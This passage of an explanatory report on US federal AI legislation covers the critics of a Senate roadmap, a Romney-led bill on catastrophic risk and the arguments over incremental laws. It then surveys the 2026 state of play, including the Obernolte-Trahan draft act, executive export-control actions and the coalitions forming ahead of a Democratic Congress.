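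Kak and Myers West, who head the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the forums a "stalling tactic" dominated by industry and said that a list of proposals was "no substitute for enforceable law". They wanted companies to have to show that a product was safe before releasing it. They also feared that the $32 billion the roadmap proposed for research would strengthen the companies that already own the computing infrastructure. They gave no evidence that the senators meant to stall, but they were right that time was running out, as that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a major AI law.

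Other critics thought the senators had neglected catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that the roadmap "largely sidestepped" the subject. The reporter's judgement was a little harsh, because the roadmap did ask committees to work out when a model should need testing before release. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican interviewed for the article, complained more generally that the United States had taken no regulatory action against catastrophic risks.

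As an alternative, Romney and three other senators, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a federal body in April 2024 to enforce safeguards on the largest models against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The proposal became a bill that December. The Center for AI Policy welcomed it in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* but conceded that it came too late to pass.

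BPC told critics who wanted faster action that broad consultation protects against "shortsighted or knee-jerk policies". A better argument for going step by step is that rules without support from both parties don't last. Biden's executive order was in force for less than 15 months. Large bills also give opponents more to object to. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) predicted that broad AI legislation would run into the same disputes over state law and liability that had blocked the privacy bills, while the much narrower Take It Down Act passed easily.

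This argument works well for scams and deepfakes, where Congress can see a law failing and fix it, but it's much less convincing for catastrophic risks. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Roll Call, said that waiting for concrete harm from the most advanced systems would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

Romanoff has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI, the regulation of frontier models (the most advanced ones), or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. His testimony dealt only with people misusing AI. Because the hearing was about scams, his silence there on these other topics is weak evidence of what he thinks.

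### Federal AI legislation in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. The most detailed proposal is probably the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would override for three years state laws on developing AI models, including those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI. According to Lau and colleagues, civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the override.

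The executive branch has been acting without Congress. In June the administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. Trahan complained, "No law. No process. No oversight."

Pressure for a law grew over the summer. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on containing AI systems. The push followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Chris Lehane, an executive at OpenAI, which incremental laws would cover, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection", Semafor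 reported. This is roughly BPC's argument for such laws.

*Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in November, describes two possible bipartisan coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite behind limits on data centres and AI development, while moderates from both parties could combine some safeguards with support for faster adoption. The center, which generally favours light regulation, prefers the moderates. Either group could call its bill bipartisan, so seeking common ground would not be enough to choose between them.

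Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
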